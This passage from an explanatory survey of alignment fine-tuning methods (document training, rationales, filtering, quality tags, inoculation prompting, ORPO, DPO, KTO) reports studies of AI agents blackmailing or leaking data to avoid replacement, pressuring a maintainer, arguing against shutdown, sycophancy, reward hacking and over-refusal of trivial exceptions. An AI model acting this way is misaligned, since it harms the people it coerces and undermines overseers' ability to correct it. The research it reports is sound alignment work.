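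Related failures have occurred outside the laboratory. A post on Anthropic's research blog describes an AI agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still using simulations to look for such behaviour in frontier models from six developers, including its own.

### Documents that explain the rules

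A developer can also teach the reasons before training on any demonstrations. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories. Kutasov and colleagues used it to teach a pretrained model the contents of Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned the model on a general set of chats. Training on a large collection of these documents and many stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because the experiment started from a pretrained model and counted only blackmail.

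Many of the stories described an AI having an ordinary but difficult conversation, and explained why it acted as it did and how it kept calm or set boundaries. The stories weren't about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

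Turning the same documents into chats, with a user asking about Claude's values and Claude answering, made the model remember the constitution less accurately. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and learns from chats how to use those facts. But a model may learn a description without applying it to itself. After the document training, the model still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

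Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether documents can determine what a model learns from a set of demonstrations. Their demonstrations expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just because they like those cheeses. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

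The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by demonstrations. In the toy calculation, the documents changed the odds before training, and the demonstrations then made the model act on the rule that already had better odds.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to safety-relevant behaviour. They wrote a specification of how an AI should regard its own replacement, explaining why fear of shutdown can distort judgement and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on documents about this specification, then on simple conversations in which an assistant followed it. They again tested the models as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent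 this.

| Model | Original misalignment | Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given level of alignment by a factor of 10 to 60. This advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. When Li and colleagues used as many as 80,000 demonstrations with written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. Demonstrations alone could therefore eventually teach this model what it needed for the test, but this took much more data.

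They also compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations did more than subrules to prevent a model from reinterpreting its rules to excuse a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules this way in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

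### How firmly documents settle the matter

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) later found that the influence of documents is easily lost. The study invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that ranks crews by skill, recent work and other criteria, but not price, while another described clerks who maximise profit. All models then received 8,192 demonstrations in which both policies selected the same crew.

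In later cases where the two policies conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time if trained on the charter documents, and chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time if trained on the profit documents. This confirms the cheese result at a larger scale. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with examples that fitted only the profit policy. After this change, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of training on those documents.

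The toy calculation makes this less surprising. Demonstrations that fit both policies don't change the odds, so only the 164 do. If each were 1.1 times as likely under the profit policy, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by about six million. A small number of mislabelled examples can therefore do far more damage when the rest of the data is ambiguous. The model described and endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation as readily as before, so questions about its principles would not have revealed the change.

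Documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations of each rule. In another experiment, the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before it.

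These documents mostly concerned arbitrary procedures, such as which crew comes first when two are tied. A model can't work out a tie-breaking rule from a general principle, so the results may understate how much explaining a value can help. They still suggest that a developer who wants a model to follow a particular rule should demonstrate it.

The kind of reason may matter less than its presence, or may matter only for some models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons. The second stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, it stated that the model should avoid harm because the country's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The resulting models differed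 little on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability. After further training that rewarded them for breaking their rules, they did so about equally often and made similar excuses.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' comparison of specifications, because the studies tested different things. National advantage is a strange reason for not hurting people, and it doesn't explain what makes an act harmful. For all three constitutions, the demonstrations came from a model instructed to consider the constitution as it reasoned, so even those for the "no reasons" version showed rules applied to cases. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution. Their result is good evidence that not every justification added to a rule makes it more robust.

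### A sentence about boxes

Small experiments allow tighter control over what the examples contain. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 150 worked mathematics problems with the final answers in boxes, a common format for mathematics. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as gifts and food, to see whether it had learned to box every answer or only answers to mathematics problems.

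After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to the other questions. This rose to 94.5% when the researchers started every training response with a sentence stating that the model always puts its final answer in a box. It was 97.4% when they excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so the model did not need direct training on writing them.

The sentence states the rule without giving a reason for using boxes, and the word "always" removes the ambiguity in the examples. The trained model also tends to write the sentence before it answers, then follow it. This is much simpler than understanding why a behaviour is right, although something similar may happen when a model writes out its ethical reasoning before choosing an action.

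A control experiment complicates even this explanation. Replacing the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" still produced boxes in 62.5% of answers on other subjects. "I always put my full effort into every question" gave 44.5%, and several other neutral sentences gave 21.5% to 24.7%. None of these sentences mentions boxes. Perhaps the model learned to associate the opening sentence with the format, and wrote that sentence whatever the subject. That would resemble the finding in *Refuse without Refusal* that models readily attach refusals to a fixed opening. The researchers offer no firm explanation. Whatever the cause, better transfer after adding a reason doesn't prove that the model used the reason's content.

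They also tested concern for animal welfare, with a better control. GPT-4.1 wrote advice that gave weight to animal suffering, then rewrote it with the same recommendations but practical reasons instead of moral ones. In one pair, both responses recommend moving a harmless spider outdoors, the first because the spider may be able to suffer and the second because this avoids a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions, and they didn't bring up animals when asked about unrelated coding tasks.

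This comes closer to testing the effect of reasons, since the recommended actions matched. But the judge scored how much concern a response expressed, and a model trained to mention suffering will score well whether or not its recommendations change. A third experiment made models argue against their own shutdown, and the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect, so reasons can strengthen undesirable behaviour as well as good behaviour.

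Training on explanations written by another model can also make a model worse at other tasks. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73% before this training. It scored 57% to 60% after training on reasons rewritten by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, but 67% to 69% when it had rewritten the reasons itself. One of Li and colleagues' released models, a Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on Claude's reasoning without the document stage, had the same problem. It scored 46%, compared with about 70% for the original model.

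For Qwen3-32B, de la Fuente and Conmy largely solved this by mixing in about 3,000 of the model's own responses to ordinary prompts. A model trained on the mixture scored 69%, and its misalignment rate stayed at 4%. Training on the same kind of data after the alignment training, instead of mixing it in, restored the score but mostly erased the aligned behaviour.

### Yes-or-no labels and human explanations

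AI models wrote the reasons in all these experiments, but DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared labels with explanations from people. They asked 303 Americans about ten situations in which following a rule seems to be a poor decision, and varied how far the alternative would break the rule. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has set a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the participants who saw this price, 92% said they would buy the flour. GPT-4o and most other models nearly always refused, and asking them to reason within an ethical framework changed little.

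The researchers fine-tuned separate models for each situation, either on people's yes-or-no answers or on those answers followed by a short explanation, such as why one cent doesn't matter. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Yes-or-no answers | Answers with explanations | Answers with explanations, tested on other situations |
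|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, explained answers worked clearly better than plain ones, even though it learned from 50 explained answers per situation and 303 plain ones. The two figures cover slightly different sets of situations, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected many of the datasets. For Gemini, plain answers worked slightly better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of plain labels can make up for the missing explanations, but GPT-4o had as many plain labels as Gemini and improved much less, so the difference between the two models remains unexplained.

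Results on standard language-understanding tasks are similarly mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on explanations and found that only one consistently beat training on labels alone. The paper concludes that training must keep a strong focus on the label. An explanation is usually much longer than a yes-or-no label, so the ordinary SFT loss mostly trains the model to reproduce the explanation's wording.

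The last column of the table is the best evidence that the models learned something general. A model trained on the price of flour became more flexible about late essays and torn shirts without granting every request. Its refusals followed the severity of the exception much as people's did, more closely than chance could explain. In the training data, the "yes" or "no" came before the explanation, so the models could not have reached their decisions by first writing a reason, as the model in the box experiment could. Training on the explanations must have changed how they judged the cases.

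## Filtering and selecting the responses to train on

Developers can also use labels to choose which responses a model trains on. They can remove bad responses, keep the best of several responses to each prompt, or give better responses more weight, and then train the model with ordinary SFT. This method is mathematically close to RL, but its results depend heavily on how the responses are selected, and removing examples of a bad behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour.

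### Filtering, sampling and weighting

The simplest method is to filter an existing dataset, as Anthropic did when it had a judge model screen its honeypot transcripts.

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones. Africa and Mani point out that the developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 all used forms of this method. *CUA-Master* (2026), a recent example, trains agents to operate a computer. In each round, it adds newly verified successes to the dataset and fine-tunes the original model on all of it. It then switches to RL to get past the plateau in progress.

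A single round of rejection sampling produces a fixed dataset, so it still counts as training on labelled data alone. Repeated rounds do not, because they involve scoring the model's new outputs between rounds.

Weighting uses each response's grade instead of a pass or fail. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, set several thresholds and include a response in the training data once for each threshold it exceeds. On Lyu and Rahmani's scale, with thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, a partial answer (grade 2) would appear once, a justified refusal (3) twice and a helpful answer (4) three times.

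### The link to reinforcement learning

RL tries to maximise the expected reward, which is the average score of the responses the model writes. Let R be the reward for a response, p its probability under the model being trained, and μ its probability under the source, meaning the older model or the people who wrote the stored responses. The expected reward is then an average over the source's responses:

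expected reward = average of R × p/μ

The ratio p/μ corrects for the difference between the new model and the source of the responses. If the new model is twice as likely as the source to produce a response, that response counts double. The equation is exact as long as the source could have produced every response the new model might produce.

The next step uses a standard inequality, which holds for any positive x:

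x ≥ 1 + log x

The two sides are equal only when x is 1. Substituting p/μ for x, and assuming that rewards are never negative, gives:

expected reward ≥ average of R × (1 + log p − log μ)

Training can change only log p, so raising the right-hand side means raising the average of R × log p. This is reward-weighted SFT, which multiplies each response's ordinary loss by its reward. If good responses have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, the bad ones disappear from the sum, leaving plain SFT on the filtered dataset.

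SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg take this bound from earlier work on RL and apply it to fine-tuning language models. The bound is exact when the new model matches the source and becomes looser as the two diverge. If x is the new model's probability of writing a given good response divided by the source's, the difference between x and 1 + log x is 0.31 when x is 2 and 6.7 when x is 10.

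### One prompt with four samples

Suppose a model can give four answers to the teacher's question about scams, each with a probability of 25%, and that four samples happen to include each answer once. Two of them explain the usual tricks and get a reward of 1. The third is a refusal and the fourth is a ready-made scam message, so both get 0. The filter keeps the two explanations, and training makes them more likely:

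| Probability of each good answer | Probability of each bad answer | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Filtering works perfectly here only because the model has no other answers and nothing links the good answers to the bad ones. In a real network, a bad answer that resembles the explanations could become more likely at first, as answer B did in the earlier example.

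Unlike the expected reward, the bound also depends on how probability is divided among the good answers. If one explanation had a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the expected reward would still be 1, but the bound would fall to 0.59. Filtered SFT therefore keeps good responses in the proportions in which they passed the filter, while RL can settle on one of them. Keeping these proportions preserves variety, but also mediocre responses that sometimes pass.

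### What the filter throws away

Qin and Springenberg show this with a choice between two levers. The right lever always pays out, and the left one pays out half the time. The source pulls each equally often, so removing the failures leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones. A model trained on this data pulls the left lever a third of the time and earns an average of 5/6, although it could earn 1 by always pulling the right.

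The same would happen if labellers accepted a vague answer half the time and a clear answer every time. The filter deletes the rejected copies of the vague answer, which are the evidence against it. Each further round of sampling and filtering would halve the odds of the vague answer, so its share would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth.

The paper's improved method, importance-weighted SFT, is meant to get this benefit without new samples. It multiplies the loss for each stored response by q/μ, where q is the response's probability under a recent copy of the model being trained, so responses that the model has come to favour count for more. In the lever example, this leads the model to pull the right lever every time. A few responses can dominate training if their weights grow too large, so the method limits the weights.

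Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 carefully selected problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. The difference is only three of the competition's 30 problems. On the GPQA science questions, the model scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary SFT.

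It's also unclear why the method helped. The dataset had one solution per problem, so unlike the lever data, it could not show which kinds of solution usually fail. The researchers had no access to Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting model's instead. The weights may simply have emphasised solutions to which that model already gave a high probability.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found that importance-weighted SFT can seriously weaken instruction following. It raised a model's AIME score from 11.3% to 17.6%, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. The paper's own method raised the AIME score to 19.4% and kept the IFEval score at 73.0%, so the improvement in mathematics did not require this loss in instruction following.

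Weighting by grades helped most when the data varied in quality. Qin and Springenberg also trained simulated robots on stored attempts at movement. For a two-legged walker with data of mixed quality, filtered SFT scored 58.8, adding grades raised this to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. The best RL method in the comparison scored 81.8. On expert data, the three supervised methods performed about equally well.

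*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a trade-off in discarding bad responses. Discarding them prevents the breakdown that training on them can cause, but a model trained only on good responses tends to stay close to its source, which limits its progress until it writes new responses. This is consistent with *Agent Q* (2024), which reported that filtering and then fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning.

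### How a selector's bias enters the model

The derivation assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants, but a reward model has its own biases. Africa and Mani prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several responses increases the share of misaligned responses if those with higher scores are more likely to be misaligned, and that choosing from more samples increases it further. If higher scores go with better behaviour, selection has the opposite effect.

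Suppose a user gives a wrong answer to a sum and asks whether it is right, and the model agrees half the time. Suppose also that the reward model slightly prefers agreement, choosing it over a correction in 60% of mixed pairs. If the developer keeps the better-scoring of two samples, then:

share that agree = 25% (both agree) + 60% × 50% (one agrees) = 55%

Fine-tuning on these responses would teach the model to agree with wrong answers 55% of the time. A second round would raise this to 60% and a third to 65%, although no one had decided that such agreement was good.

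Africa and Mani tested rejection sampling on models they had deliberately made misaligned. They ran the experiment five times for each combination of four faults and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The misaligned model generated several responses to each prompt, and a separately trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, selected the best one for SFT.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Average change, percentage points |
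|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 13 of 20 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 |
| Relying on misleading cues in the data | 8 of 20 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 |

The first two faults usually decreased, but they decreased about as often (in 14 and 16 of 20 runs) when the researchers trained the same models on one unselected response per prompt.

Sycophancy decreased in only two of the 20 runs with rejection sampling. The average increase was small, but a result this lopsided is very unlikely to be chance. Without selection, sycophancy decreased in six of 20 runs and fell by 0.7 points on average. This suggests that the reward model favoured agreement, though the difference between two runs and six is too small to be conclusive. With the study's other selection methods, which did not use this reward model, high-scoring responses were mostly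 no more misaligned than low-scoring ones.

Rejection sampling is also limited to the responses the model writes. If a model agrees with wrong answers 80% of the time, four samples will all agree with the wrong answer in about 41% of cases, and even a perfect selector could not find a good response. The developer then has to drop the prompt or get a response from somewhere else.

### Dropping a response or replacing it

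Dropping a prompt and replacing its response can have very different effects. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* had traced most of the safety-relevant behaviour of Gemini models to pretraining and SFT, so filtering the SFT data seemed a natural way to remove bad traits. It often worked surprisingly badly. In June 2026, Google DeepMind examined the reasons in a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*

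The study looked at three traits of a Gemini 3 Flash model trained only with SFT. The model expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents, and blackmailed people in a version of the email-agent scenario. Ai2's Olmo 3 did not show these traits to the same degree after its own SFT stage, although it may have avoided blackmail only because it did not notice the opportunity.

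DeepMind took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the responses. The date confusion and blackmail persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, but not with Olmo's original responses, which came from other companies' models. Tests with responses from two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, confirmed that the choice of teacher mattered. Negative emotion, by contrast, decreased when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

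The researchers then looked for the responses that carried each trait. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini response or the Olmo response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected 540 prompts for which either response involved role-play. They trained four versions for each set:

| Selected prompts (5% to 7% of the data) | All other prompts | Trait after training |
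|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo responses | Mostly absent |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Mostly absent |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Present |

In the last two rows, replacing Gemini's responses on a small set of prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The earlier calculation with two competing rules suggests why. Deleting an example gives it a ratio of 1, so the odds still depend on the thousands of examples that remain. Replacing its response can give it a ratio below 1, which counts against the trait.

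DeepMind had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails, and the experiments narrowed them down:

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait, which lead to stronger forms | Still possible |
| The model picks up the trait from unrelated text written by its teacher (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
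| The data lead the model to identify as Gemini, so it adopts the Gemini persona it learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits responded differently |
| The remaining responses suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The data do not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior | Does not explain date confusion or blackmail, but may explain negative emotion |
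| Some prompts cause the trait whatever the response | Does not explain date confusion or blackmail |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

Subliminal learning would be the hardest of these for a filter to stop. In Anthropic's example, a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls. But the effect occurs only when both models come from the same base model, and the two Gemini models came from different ones.

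The two surviving explanations are hard to separate, because both predict that related examples will make up for those a filter removes. Blackmail seemed to spread especially easily. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the data, increased the blackmail rate. These prompts were chosen because Gemini or Olmo had refused them. DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily role-plays, and that many kinds of response can pass on this habit. Date confusion depended much more on the prompts that mentioned dates.

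These are preliminary results from one family of models, and the blackmail scenario is highly artificial. But they fit other evidence that checking examples one at a time is not enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

The results suggest that developers do better to keep a difficult prompt and replace the response with a better one. T0's developers instead left out potentially harmful prompts. Replacing a response requires a teacher model that already behaves well on such prompts. DeepMind suggests that developers could first use RL to train this teacher, then use SFT to pass its behaviour on to later models.

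## Training on bad responses as well as good ones

Filtering out bad responses also removes examples of what a model should avoid. Developers can instead keep these responses and label them as bad. They can put the label in the text that the model reads, or use it in the loss to penalise the bad response or compare it with a better one. These methods often suppress bad responses more directly than SFT does, but some can also make good responses less likely.

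### Quality tags

The simplest method keeps the SFT loss and puts a label in front of each response. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) turned human comparisons into training texts, each with a question, the word "Bad" followed by the worse answer, and the word "Good" followed by the better one. The loss covered the answers but not the labels. After training, adding the label "Good" to a user's question makes the model write the kind of answer that followed this word in training. Paired answers are often alike, so a model could lower its loss by copying the first one. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

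They applied the method to models such as GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and hired 75 people to compare its responses with those of other models. The table gives the results for harmlessness in conversation.

| Alternative to Chain of Hindsight | Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight | Tie | Raters preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 49.6% | 35.9% | 14.5% |
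| SFT on good responses | 44.0% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| SFT with one tag per response | 42.4% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| SFT with a penalty on bad responses | 56.8% | 28.7% | 14.5% |
| RL with a reward model | 40.3% | 38.8% | 20.9% |

Training on the bad answers therefore helped, and training on both answers together helped more than using a single tag. The advantage over SFT was smaller for helpfulness (34.7% against 19.6%), and the smallest models did slightly worse with the method than with SFT. The researchers trained the RL model themselves in 2023, and it was small, so the RL result is weak evidence about RL as developers now use it.

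In theory, training with a single tag per response should work no better than filtering out the bad responses. If a model has learned the tagged data perfectly, then given the tag "good" it produces responses in the same proportions as in the filtered data. In the lever example, it would still pull the worse lever a third of the time. Any advantage of tags must come from what the model learns from the bad responses, which may contain useful facts and language as well as mistakes.

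Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, found this pattern when they used tags from the start of pretraining. They used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Text generated after the "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. Filtering was also effective, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. The tagged models were mostly as capable as ordinary ones, but did worse on a test of writing programs.

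Tags also worked better when training used them throughout. In a test of whether models reveal personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in only the second half of training, and 0.0023 with tags in roughly the last tenth. Prompts designed to extract such information needed ten rounds of improvement to raise the score of the model with tags throughout to the level that a model with late tags reached after one. Scores were still rising after ten rounds, so the tags did not make any model safe against a determined attacker.

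SteerLM, a method from Nvidia, replaces the two tags with several grades. According to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), developers first train a model to grade responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and toxicity. They use this grading model to label a large dataset, then fine-tune a language model to write each response given its prompt and grades. When the fine-tuned model is used, the prompt asks for the best grades, such as 4 for helpfulness and 0 for toxicity. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied this method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

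*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original SteerLM method ensures that a model's responses match the requested grades. Its revised version samples several responses from the trained model and trains it further to match the distribution that a reward model implies. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the SFT model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model gave the text very low probability. This version differed from Nvidia's, so the original may be more stable.

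Quality tags have not become a standard part of training. The recipe Lambert described in 2026 consists mainly of SFT, RL and model merging. Labelling bad behaviour in the prompt has continued in another form.

### Inoculation prompting

Some datasets teach both a useful skill and a bad trait, and a developer may be unable to separate the two. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the bad trait to the training prompts, then omits it when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one of their tests, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included a statement that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

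The calculation with an assistant and a villain suggests why. Insecure code in reply to an ordinary request is more likely to come from the villain, so each example raises the villain's share. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the example is about equally likely under both characters and the villain's share hardly changes. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so fitting the data requires less change to the model's general behaviour.

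If this account is right, an instruction should work better when it brings out the trait before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found this in separate experiments with the same technique, including one on code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs.

In the insecure-code experiment, the control that presented the code as teaching material worked in much the same way. But some misaligned answers returned when Dubiński and colleagues worded their test questions like the teaching requests. Inoculation can therefore leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the instruction. The developer must also know which trait to name.

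### Penalties in the loss

A more direct approach is to change the loss to penalize bad responses. The crudest version reverses the sign of the SFT loss to make the response less likely. This pushes each token's logit down with strength 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and it never stops.

Unlikelihood training uses a gentler penalty for each token of a bad response:

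penalty = −log(1 − p)

Here the size of the gradient on the token's logit is p, the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The gradient is fifty times larger for a token with a probability of 50% than for one with a probability of 1%.

But the penalty applies to every token in a bad response, including harmless ones. In the question about 9.11 and 9.9, the two answers differ only in the last token, so penalizing the wrong answer would also discourage the words it shares with the right one. This may explain why results have been uneven. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for code. It also produced the worst programs of all the methods. Liu and colleagues found that adding such a penalty to SFT made the model worse. In the table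 above, the resulting model did no better against Chain of Hindsight than the pretrained model did.

ORPO, the loss that Hong and colleagues proposed after seeing rejected responses become more likely during SFT, sets its penalty by comparing two responses. It uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

ratio = odds of the chosen response / odds of the rejected response

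loss = SFT loss on the chosen response − λ × log(ratio / (1 + ratio))

In this formula, p is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so response length matters less, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the chosen response has p = 0.5 and the rejected one has p = 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, the ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. If p for the rejected response falls to 0.2, the ratio rises to 4 and the penalty falls to 0.22. Training needs only one stage and no second copy of the model.

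In 2024, Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model, on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. Phi-2 won 48.4% of comparisons after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and then DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO.

The comparison with DPO may overstate ORPO's advantage. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 with SFT and DPO in the same way, its output was too poor to evaluate, which suggests that their DPO training was not working well. A fairer comparison is with Zephyr β, a version of Mistral 7B that other developers trained with SFT and DPO. Zephyr β won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and the best Mistral model trained with ORPO won 91.4%, a difference within the margin of error. AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences among answers to ordinary requests,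 so none of these figures show that ORPO teaches a model to avoid harm.

### Comparing two responses directly

DPO gets its loss from the goal of RL with a reward model. That goal is to write responses with high rewards while staying close to a reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT. Mathematically, the ideal model for this goal is:

ideal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

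The number β sets how strongly the model must stay close to the reference, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. No one can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be turned around to give the reward:

reward = β × log(ideal probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. As with an ordinary reward model, the difference between two rewards represents the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response. DPO therefore puts the language model's own probabilities into the formula and trains it to predict the labels:

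margin = log(p / reference) for the chosen response − log(p / reference) for the rejected response

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. The gradient pushes the two log-probabilities apart with equal strength, and the push weakens as the margin grows.

In the toy case with an aligned answer A, a misaligned answer B in the same style and an off-topic answer C, the pairwise loss depends on the difference between A's and B's logits. The shared feature u cancels in that difference, leaving only 0.6a. With β set to 1, the gradient is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30 for a and zero for u. The table compares SFT, the pairwise loss, and the sum of the two.

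| Loss | A, B and C after 1 step | A, B and C after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.19, 0.09 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.22, 0.18, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
| Both added together | 0.33, 0.23, 0.45 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.08 |

From the starting values of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, the pairwise loss lowers B immediately and hardly affects C. After ten steps the model still gives the off-topic answer more than half the time, because the pairwise loss does not train it to sound like an assistant. Developers therefore usually run SFT before DPO, and ORPO includes the SFT loss. In the toy case, the sum of the SFT and pairwise losses gives the best result after ten steps, although B still rises slightly at first.

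Pairs are not always available. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button has judged one response, with nothing to compare it with. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only such good-or-bad labels. Let r be the log of a response's probability divided by its reference probability, and let z be an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference overall. Leaving out the weights for the two kinds of label, the loss is:

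loss for a good response = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

loss for a bad response = 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

KTO should therefore make good responses more likely than the model's general drift would, and bad responses less likely. The gradient is largest when r is near z and shrinks as r moves away in either direction, so examples that the model fits very badly have little effect on training. This helps if those examples are mislabelled, but not if they are rare and important. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat pair-based methods for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also doesn't require developers to reject one of two acceptable refusals, which can cause serious problems in DPO.

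### Do models learn the ranking?

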